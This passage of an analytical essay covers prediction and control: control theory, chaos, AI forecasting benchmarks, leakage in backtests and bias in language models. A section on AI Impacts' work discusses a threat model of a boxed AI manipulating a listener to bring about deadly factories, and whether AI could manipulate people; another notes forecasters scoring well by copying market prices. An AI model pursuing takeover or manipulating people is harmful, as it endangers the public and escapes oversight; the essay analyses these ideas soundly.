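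Conant and Ashby acknowledged that needlessly complicated regulators can be optimal without being models, and that "model" can be defined in many ways. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be efficient, but their proof does not establish this for any rich sense of "model".

The paper also distinguishes between responding to an error and responding to its cause, which matters more for the link between prediction and control. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cause, and its temperature can rise without falling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation, but one that detects the cause early enough may. Foresight therefore improves control, but it only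 has to reach as far ahead as the response takes to work.

### How much information a controller needs

Control engineers have worked out how much information a controller needs to hold an unstable system steady. Suppose that at each step the system multiplies small deviations by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one for each independent direction in which it can drift. The data-rate theorem, which several groups proved in different versions in the early 2000s, requires the controller to receive more than

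Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the factors larger than 1 in size. Directions in which deviations shrink cost nothing.

Suppose a quantity doubles at each step and also receives a random push from a range of width d. If the controller knows the quantity to within an interval of width w, one step later that interval has grown to 2w + d. A one-bit message tells the controller which half of the interval contains the quantity. This reduces the width to w + d/2, so the uncertainty still grows at every step. A two-bit message reduces the width to (2w + d)/4, and with such a message at every step, the width settles at d/2. The controller can then cancel most of the deviation at each step and keep the quantity within bounds forever. Without random pushes, one bit per step would keep the uncertainty constant.

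The growth factors in the theorem also limit forecasts, but they affect forecasting and control differently. In the pinball example, errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce, which adds about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) to the precision a forecast needs. Forecasting 12 bounces to within a couple of centimetres therefore takes about 28 extra bits of precision about the launch, all of it in advance. Someone who could nudge the ball after each bounce would need a little over 2.3 bits per bounce to keep it on a chosen path, however many times it bounced.

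That comparison uses the theorem's most favourable assumptions. The deviations must stay small enough for a linear description to hold, and the controller must be able to push in the right directions, hard enough and in time. In a tightly coupled plant of the kind Perrow described, trouble may spread before an operator can respond. In the atmosphere, the errors in today's forecasts double in about a day. A single direction growing at that rate would add one bit per day to the theorem's sum, but the air has a huge number of directions in which deviations can grow, many of them small-scale and fast-growing, and each adds to the sum. Nobody can push on more than a few of them.

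### Driving a network through a few nodes

A controller can rarely act on every part of a complex system, so it helps to know how many parts it must act on. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási gave a method for calculating this number. They treated a network as a linear system, in which each node's value changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the values of the nodes that point to it. The network is controllable if outside signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite time.

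The minimum number of driver nodes, the nodes that need their own signal, depends on the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the network has N nodes and this set has M links, the minimum is N − M, or 1 if N − M is zero.

Suppose one hub points to three other nodes. All three links start at the hub, so only one of them can be in the set, and the network needs 4 − 1 = 3 driver nodes. A signal to the hub moves the other three nodes in fixed proportions, and the controller needs two more signals to move them independently. In a chain of four nodes, all three links can be in the set, so one driver node is enough.

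Liu and his colleagues applied the method to dozens of real networks. The networks that regulate genes in cells needed signals to about 80% of their nodes, while some social networks needed very few. The driver nodes tended not to be hubs, and their number depended mostly on how many links each node in the network had.

Noah Cowan and others replied in 2012 that these counts depend on leaving out what each node does on its own. Most real quantities decay towards some resting level when nothing acts on them. If the three nodes in the example decay at different speeds, a suitably timed signal to the hub can set all three independently, so the network needs one driver instead of three. Cowan's group showed that with such decay a single signal is enough to control any network, as long as it reaches every node.

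Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert objected that by 2011 experimenters could turn skin cells into stem cells by activating only four genes, which is hard to reconcile with a need to control 80% of them. Moving a cell from one stable state to another is far easier than moving it from any state to any other, because the cell's own dynamics complete most of the change. Control can also be harder than the number of driver nodes suggests. Jie Sun and Adilson Motter found in 2013 that a network that is controllable in theory can be impossible to control in practice through a few nodes, because the calculations become too sensitive to rounding errors. The number of driver nodes is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to steer a cell or an economy.

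### Controlling chaos

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast also lets small pushes have large effects. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to exploit this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically has many steady states and repeating cycles that it could follow forever if undisturbed, but all of them are unstable, so it never stays on one for long. Their method is to wait until the system passes close to a suitable one and then hold it there with small corrections.

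In the fish pond from earlier sections, for example, the Freshman's rule, 4r(1 − r), keeps a population at exactly 75% of the maximum where it is, but turns any small deviation e into about −2e a week later. A population at 76% falls to 72.96% the next week and soon swings wildly.

Once the pond is near 75%, a manager can keep it there by adding or removing fish each week, in an amount equal to 2e. At 76%, she adds fish worth 2% of the maximum, and the pond comes to 74.96%. The following week's correction is 0.08%, and later ones are close to zero. She may have to wait before she starts, because the pond comes within one percentage point of 75% in only about 1.5% of weeks, or roughly once every 68 weeks.

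Suppose she can count the fish only to within 0.1% of the maximum, which is accurate enough to forecast about six and a half weeks ahead. With weekly corrections based on equally accurate counts, she can keep the pond within about 0.2% of its target for as long as she keeps counting.

Some unstable systems can be controlled without measurements. A pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest touch, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a pendulum with a 20-centimetre rod and a pivot that moves one centimetre either way, the threshold is about 32 vibrations per second. The same method holds up a double pendulum, which has one rod hanging from another and moves chaotically when it swings freely. The motor makes the same motion whatever the pendulum does, so it has no variety of response. This works because the vibration makes the upright position stable,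 which is the kind of buffering that the popular version of Ashby's law leaves out.

### Whether chaos limits the value of intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the mathematics of chaos to a hypothetical superintelligence with as much thinking power as it wants, bound only by the laws of physics. By the horizon formula, better measurements would do little to improve even its forecasts of a chaotic system. They argue that because planning depends on prediction, chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence".

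AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about AI taking over the world. In one, a machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with deadly factories. The paper calls such a plan ridiculous because some step would depend on something chaotic. It also argues that people may be harder to manipulate than many fear. Chaos among neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original.

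The argument about the boxed machine is sound. The plan gives the machine one chance to act and no way to correct the result, and the horizon formula applies under those conditions. The argument about manipulation is weaker, since a persuader doesn't have to simulate a listener's neurons. She can watch how he reacts to each remark before choosing the next one.

Critics make a similar point about the whole argument, which is that an agent usually has a goal other than prediction and may be able to achieve it without forecasting the chaotic part. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so that it spends little time among the bumpers. If an agent can't avoid the chaos, it may be able to suppress it. Experimental fusion reactors hold a turbulent plasma in place by adjusting magnetic fields thousands of times a second, although nobody could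 forecast the plasma's motion for long.

Frequent adjustment can also replace long forecasts in ordinary decisions. Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) modelled a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment at a cost for each change. They found that accurate short-range forecasts can be worth much more than accurate long-range ones, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. A shop that reorders every week needs to know roughly what it will sell next week. A company deciding whether to build a dam cannot adjust this way, so the limits on long forecasts matter as much there as Heninger and Johnson suppose.

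Another objection is that people face the same chaos and have still learned to plan, build and govern better than their ancestors did. Chaos would hold back a more intelligent agent only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and the mathematics does not imply that they have.

AI Impacts accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board. It also accepts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, as long as someone adjusts the inputs every day. It then discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. They cite, among other evidence, Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies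 that the data would look the same if leaders also needed other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks the argument suggests that extra intelligence brings a smaller advantage than one might expect, but not that the advantage is close to zero.

Chaos puts some forecasts out of reach of any intelligence, as Heninger and Johnson argue, but their critics are right that it does not put control out of reach. But the critics' examples show that control often depends on things other than intelligence. The pond manager's rule is one line of arithmetic, and most of her success comes from counting the fish every week and having a way to add or remove them. Intelligence helped Ott, Grebogi and Yorke find the method, and it might find others for systems that nobody can yet control. For an economy or an electorate, no one knows how many directions of drift there are, how fast each one grows or which interventions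 affect them, so no one can yet use the data-rate theorem to calculate how much information controlling either would take.

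## How close AI forecasters are to a ceiling

Meteorologists can use the equations of air motion to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable. Nobody has such equations for careers, hit songs or elections, so evidence of a ceiling has to come from how well people and machines have forecast them. That evidence is hard to interpret, because a forecast can fail even if the outcome was predictable. The forecaster may have lacked data that someone could have collected.

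### Predicting children's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, forecasters had unusually rich data and still did poorly. The data came from a survey that has followed more than 4,000 American families, most of them with unmarried parents, since their children were born around 2000. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the challenge and published the results in 2020. The 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also saw six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

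Salganik's group scored the forecasts by R², the fraction by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best machine-learning entries.

These scores show how little the teams could predict from this survey, but a better survey might have allowed better forecasts. The data stopped six years before the outcomes, so they could not include a divorce or a change of school at age 12. The teams also had only about 2,000 families with known outcomes to learn from, too few to find subtle patterns among 13,000 variables. In a 2024 paper reporting interviews with 40 of the families, Ian Lundberg and colleagues distinguished between errors caused by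 what a survey leaves out and errors caused by having too few cases to learn from. They expected both in many attempts to predict how a life will go.

### Hit songs in parallel worlds

Running the same events several times is a more direct way to look for a ceiling. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with Music Lab, the artificial music market that Colbaugh and colleagues later analysed. More than 14,000 website visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

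The worlds produced different hits. The experiment judged the quality of songs by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. One song ranked 26th in quality came first in one world and 40th in another. Results differed more between worlds when the site listed songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors.

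Repeated runs let us calculate a ceiling on forecast accuracy. Suppose the variance in downloads across all songs and worlds is 100, and the variance for the same song in different worlds is 40. A forecaster who knows only the song can explain at most 60% of the variance.

Music Lab therefore gives better evidence of irreducible uncertainty than the Fragile Families Challenge, but only for a forecaster who knows just the songs and the audience's general tastes. Different people visited each world, in a different order, so a forecaster who knew who would arrive next and what each visitor liked could have done better. So could one who waited for the first few hundred downloads, since early leads tend to last.

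### Predicting which posts will spread

Travis Martin, Jake Hofman, Watts and colleagues looked for a similar ceiling outside the laboratory in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They tried to predict how widely links posted on Twitter would spread, using data about the content and the person who posted it. Their best models explained less than half of the variance. Most of the explained variance came from how widely the same person's earlier posts had spread, and data about the content added little.

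Real posts cannot be rerun, so Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network that resembled Twitter. This let them give the forecaster perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's quality, meaning how likely people were to pass it on. The forecaster could make much better predictions, but only with this knowledge and when all the posts were equally good. Small errors in judging quality, or small differences in quality between posts, sharply lowered the ceiling on accuracy.

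The simulation suggests that more data about users would not make the spread of posts fully predictable. It doesn't show that the models were already close to the ceiling on real Twitter, because the simulated ceiling depends on how well anyone can judge a post before it spreads. In 2016, software was poor at judging whether a joke was funny. A current language model might do better, and repeating the study with one would show how much of the unexplained half of the variation came from weak models of content.

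### Prediction markets against simple models

Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability forecast. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the study found that the markets' root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 3% lower than the models' for American football games and 6% lower for films' box-office takings.

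Reeves thinks the small gap suggests that the simple models were already close to the best possible. Alexander replies that the gap looks small partly because of the information the models already used. The football model used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. Adding those records to a model that used only home advantage improved it about twice as much as switching to the market did. The simple film model used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people searched for it online, which was already enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

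Sport is also designed to be unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched, because fans would lose interest if the stronger side always won. To address this objection, Goel and colleagues rescored only the games between a winning team and a losing one, 37% of their data. Even in these lopsided games, the better of two betting markets had only a small advantage. Its typical error in the winning margin was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model with win-loss records and 15.1 for the model that used only home advantage.

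Several methods reached nearly the same error, which is some evidence of a floor, at least when forecasting football games from public information. But the markets and the models had much the same public information, and none could use private facts such as an injury that a team had concealed. The result also doesn't apply to politics. Alexander calculates that sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat their baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Some of those questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

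Alexander also asked an AI coding tool to repeat the sports comparison with current prices from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The tool's answer was nearly the same small gap as in 2010, but he could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

### Sunstein's argument from missing data

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI cannot overcome these limits. His working paper, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, responds to claims that AI could make central economic planning work. Sunstein thinks some outcomes, such as a coin toss, depend on too many variables to calculate. Others come from complex systems whose parts influence one another. On these he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1964 of the "actual impossibility" of predicting what such systems will do. For example, whether two people fall in love may depend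 on their childhoods and on that morning's weather.

Sunstein's main evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, where he says the AI models did only slightly better than chance. That is true of four of the six outcomes, but for grades and hardship the models reduced the squared error by about a fifth. More strikingly, they did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

His argument also supports a narrower conclusion than "AI cannot predict complex systems", because he concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might succeed. He says AI will struggle "not because it is AI but because it does not have enough data", so the limit depends on data and could move as people collect more. Even a coin toss is predictable under the right conditions. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had a machine built that tosses a coin so consistently that it always lands the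 same way up.

Sunstein also accepts that AI may give accurate probabilities for complex events, sometimes better than people's, and that its probability ranges may narrow as it improves. He insists that for some problems the ranges cannot narrow much, but the Fragile Families data are too limited to show which problems those are. His warning is more persuasive for planners than for forecasters, because a planner needs to know what will happen to particular firms and families, while a probability is useful to someone forecasting an election.

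### The ForecastBench results

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

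Half of the questions on ForecastBench are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and often about one-off events. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Extending the trend in model scores, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

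AI forecasters seem to have caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

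"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These are too high to reject equal accuracy, but the superforecasters could still have a modest lead.

The comparison also relies on human forecasts from July 2024, the only time the superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of AI systems on later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The projected milestone was therefore reached early, but only against the superforecasters' 2024 performance.

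Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They usually work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. The company has a commercial interest, but its criticism of the comparison is fair.

### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question, so a system could score well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a system that only copied the prices would have scored. Dominus is a pseudonym, and the author has published the code for the analysis.

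ForecastBench converts an adjusted Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which always saying 50% scores about 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Dominus calculated that a system that copied every market price would score 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. But of the 527 entries with enough questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. With so many tests, a few entries would appear to beat the price by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did significantly better.

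ForecastBench also ran its own simple models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Nearly all their skill on market questions therefore came from the people who had set the price, and copying the price exactly would have scored higher still. The superforecasters could also see the price, so the models' access to it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast without a human crowd.

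### The Metaculus results

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For each question, b is the probability that a team of ten top bots gave to the actual outcome, and p is the probability that a team of ten professionals gave it. The bots' score is the average of 100 × ln(b/p) across questions, so zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the series of scores.

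| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|--|--|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals beat the bots in all four comparisons up to mid-2025, three by a statistically significant margin. A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

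People still did better than bots in the individual rankings. Four professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing the right bots also mattered.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which is consistent with a leaderboard that Telling the Future published about two weeks earlier, with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. Its author, Robert de Neufville, works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. One win among hundreds of entrants is weaker evidence of typical accuracy than the team comparison, because the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilful.

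These results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, Scott Alexander went slightly further and wrote that AI systems equal or beat top humans on such questions. AI systems are probably weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to still thought superforecasters were better at these.

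### Leaks and giveaways in tests on past events

Live contests take months, so developers often use backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. The model must not have access to the outcomes, which is hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can make a model look better than it is.

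The simplest problem with testing AI forecasters on past events is that information about the outcome can leak to them. Developers may limit a model's web searches to pages published before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. In one search limited to the first nine months of 2024, a page dated January mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee announced in October. Search engines also use later information to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A model's training data may also include material from after its official cutoff date.

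A model can also sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that the answer is already known. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a developer puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, that answer must be no. A model that knows the test date can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

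Questions written from later news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand unless they had reason to expect it. Simple classifiers that did no real forecasting correctly answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

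Human forecasts can also leak into a test, because many questions come from forecasting sites where people have been giving probabilities for months. A model that finds those probabilities can match the crowd by repeating them. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, which is close to what Dominus did for ForecastBench.

Reckless forecasts can also win a contest if many questions depend on one event. Suppose a hundred questions all turn on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% each time scores 0.25 whoever wins. One who assumes a particular party will win scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Her average is 0.5, twice as bad, but she has an even chance of coming first.

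Paleka and colleagues did not prove that these flaws inflated any particular published result, and they found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other tests. Forecasting live events prevents leaked outcomes and giveaway questions, but not copying or gambling.

### Reeves and Alexander on the room for improvement

AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters, and Reeves and Alexander disagree about how much further they will improve. Reeves argues that people may already be near the limit, in which case AI will level off at or slightly above the best humans. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond them.

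Alexander measures skill on a scale based on Metaculus results, where GPT-4 scores 0, a forecaster who always says 50% scores −20, and perfect foresight scores about 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at about 30, professional human forecasters at 35, and Samotsvety, a leading team of forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, at how high AI could score.

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study, it reaches 56.
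- If AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players, it reaches about 85.

For the chess anchor, Alexander notes that programs can now beat top players even when they start about 2.4 pawns down, which he rounds up to three. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he triples the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

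The anchors are sensitive to the scores behind them, some of which Alexander says he guessed with rough arithmetic and help from AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the team's lead over the professionals falls from 15 points to 5, so the second anchor drops from 65 to 45. The chess anchor, which adds three times that lead to Samotsvety's score, becomes 55.

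The chess anchor also assumes much of what it needs to show. Both players can see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so better calculation can in principle remove every error. Forecasters of human affairs never have complete information. Alexander answers the objection that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times, but he doesn't address this difference in information. The other two anchors assume that the next advance will be as large as an earlier one, and nothing about markets or Samotsvety makes that likely.

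The disagreement is smaller in practical terms than the scores suggest. Alexander imagines a market that puts an event at 50%, and the event then happens. At scores of 56, 65 and 85, the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. To translate this into Brier scores, suppose that half of the events priced at 50% happen and that the AI is calibrated. If its probabilities for these events have variance v, then

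average probability given to events that happen = 0.5 + 2v,

expected Brier score = 0.25 − v.

An average of 54% implies v = 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.23, while an average of 62% implies v = 0.06 and a score of 0.19. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25, so even at 62%, Alexander's most optimistic anchor, about three-quarters of the expected error on these questions would remain.

Alexander thinks smaller gains would still be valuable, since people often consult a market to find out whether an event is closer to 55% or 75% likely. He also expects far more room for improvement on some questions than on others. He suggests that a genius who understood both AI and economics could say almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on future laws and elections.

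### Why a plateau would not prove a limit

If AI forecasters stopped improving at about the human level, Reeves's view would become more plausible, but other explanations would remain. Systems that rely on market prices will tend to level off near the market's accuracy. Systems that read the same news and learn from the same human writing may also make the same errors.

The test can create a plateau. If the people running it record 3% of the answers wrongly, a forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0.03 instead of zero. A change in the questions can also make skill appear to fall. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench's market questions dropped from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. The index dropped because it depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

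The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve is the average of P(1 − P), where P is each event's true probability given her information. Nobody can observe P for a one-off event such as an election, so nobody can calculate this minimum directly. A forecaster's record shows that the minimum is no higher than her expected score, but the minimum might be much lower, even if she is well calibrated.

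It is hard to tell whether a market price is the best possible forecast. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a better Brier score for superforecasters (0.086) than for the market (0.101) on 16 races. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still undecided, but the superforecasters led either way. This is the company's own count, and Iowa alone accounts for about 40% of the gap. The superforecasters gave Democrats better odds than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four, so one correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the superforecasters' lead.

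Profits from betting against market prices are another sign that those prices could be more accurate. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bet $100,000 on Kalshi where its AI's forecasts differed from the price, and that it gained 6% between June and September. A few months of profit could be luck, but years of it would show that prices had not reached the lowest achievable error.

To support the claim of a limit, researchers would have to try to beat the best forecasts and fail. They could start by averaging the forecasts of several differently built AI systems and human teams. If the average were more accurate than the best single forecaster, that forecaster could still have improved by using the group's combined information. They could then give the systems more computing time, or new data such as private polls, on a random half of the questions. If scores stopped improving whatever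 the researchers added, the best explanation would be a limit on how accurate forecasts can be with the information people can realistically obtain. Selz and Craig ran a similar test on weather forecasts, reducing the starting errors in a model until further reductions no longer let it forecast further ahead.

Where researchers can rerun events, as in Music Lab, they can measure the limit on prediction directly. They could ask AI systems to predict the hits in a new set of parallel worlds, then compare the systems' accuracy with the ceiling calculated from the differences between worlds. This would show how close the systems come to the ceiling, but only for a small, artificial market.

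## Whether models inherit human biases

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may learn people's mistakes along with their knowledge. If they do, their forecasts could be wrong where human forecasts are, however much computing power they have. An inherited bias is a systematic error that a model makes because its human-made training data contains that error.

People who say that models inherit human biases may mean any of three things:

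- Models reproduce associations in text, such as the link between nursing and women.
- Models make human errors of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate.
- Models' forecasts err where human forecasts err, for instance by being too optimistic about the same technologies.

The oldest and strongest evidence is about associations. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of web pages. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers found that flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and that typical European-American names were closer than typical African-American names. Psychologists had already found the same associations in people by timing their reactions.

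An association in text can be accurate. Caliskan's group also measured how strongly 50 occupation names were associated with women, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with the share of women in those jobs. A forecaster guessing the sex of a hospital's next nurse would do better using that association. Reproducing associations therefore doesn't show that a model misjudges probabilities, or that it misjudges them as people do.

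### How training could pass on errors

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word of human-written text. It scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 70% of articles about new railway lines say that the line will open on time, but only 40% of the lines do. A model that continued such articles perfectly would predict an on-time opening in 70% of them. But its training data would also include later reports of the delays, so it could learn the 40% figure too. The theory of training does not determine which figure the model would give if asked for a forecast.

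Pretraining could also produce a human-like error that the model didn't copy from people. In ordinary text, a number that appears just before an estimate is usually relevant to it, as an asking price is to a sale price. A model that learned to keep later numbers close to earlier ones would predict text well. It might then keep its estimates close to an arbitrary number, even if no writer in its training data had made that mistake.

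Developers then fine-tune the model, first on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and often on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters can't check a forecast about next year, so they may reward whatever sounds plausible to them. In the standard theory, the ideal result of this training gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(s(y)/β),

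where π₀(y) is its probability before training, s(y) is a score estimated from the raters' choices, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer the first three times out of four. The usual scoring method makes the difference in their scores ln 3, so the odds in favour of the first answer become 3^(1/β) to 1. That is 9 to 1 if β is 0.5 and 59,049 to 1 if β is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into an answer that the model gives almost every time.

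### Errors of judgement in language models

Anchoring is the tendency to make an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 paper discussed below, gives an example of a test for it. Researchers ask a model what percentage of a budget it would allocate to some purpose. Then they repeat the question, but first ask whether it would allocate more than 74%. If the answers move towards 74%, the model is anchoring.

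*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment that found anchoring in GPT-3's numerical estimates. Results for later models are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that anchoring varies with the model family and the wording of the question. It also cites a study of price negotiations that found less anchoring in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that models and people may behave alike through different processes.

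*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models with people. It gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, and asked each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences. In one, people who have just received $1,000 tend to choose a further $500 for certain over an even chance of another $1,000, while people who have just received $2,000 tend to choose an even chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $500. Both groups are choosing between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. The other ten were about beliefs, including whether people ignore base rates or expect a run of heads to make tails more likely.

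The larger and more recent models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave human-like answers to five of the six preference questions but mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave mostly rational answers to only two of the belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may explain the trend in preferences, but they did not test this.

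Forecasting depends on beliefs, so these results count against the idea that a model trained on more human text must make more of the errors people make. But the questions are famous, and many books and web pages explain the right answers, so the models may have recalled those explanations instead of reasoning well.

### Forecasting a simple series

Bini and colleagues also tested models on newly simulated data, whose future values they could not have looked up. Each value in a series was

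x(t) = ρ·x(t − 1) + noise,

which is the same equation as for the recovering lake in the section on failures. The persistence ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next step, so the best forecast s steps ahead is ρˢ times the current value. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next step and about 0.5 for five steps ahead. People usually overestimate persistence, so they expect a high value to stay high for too long.

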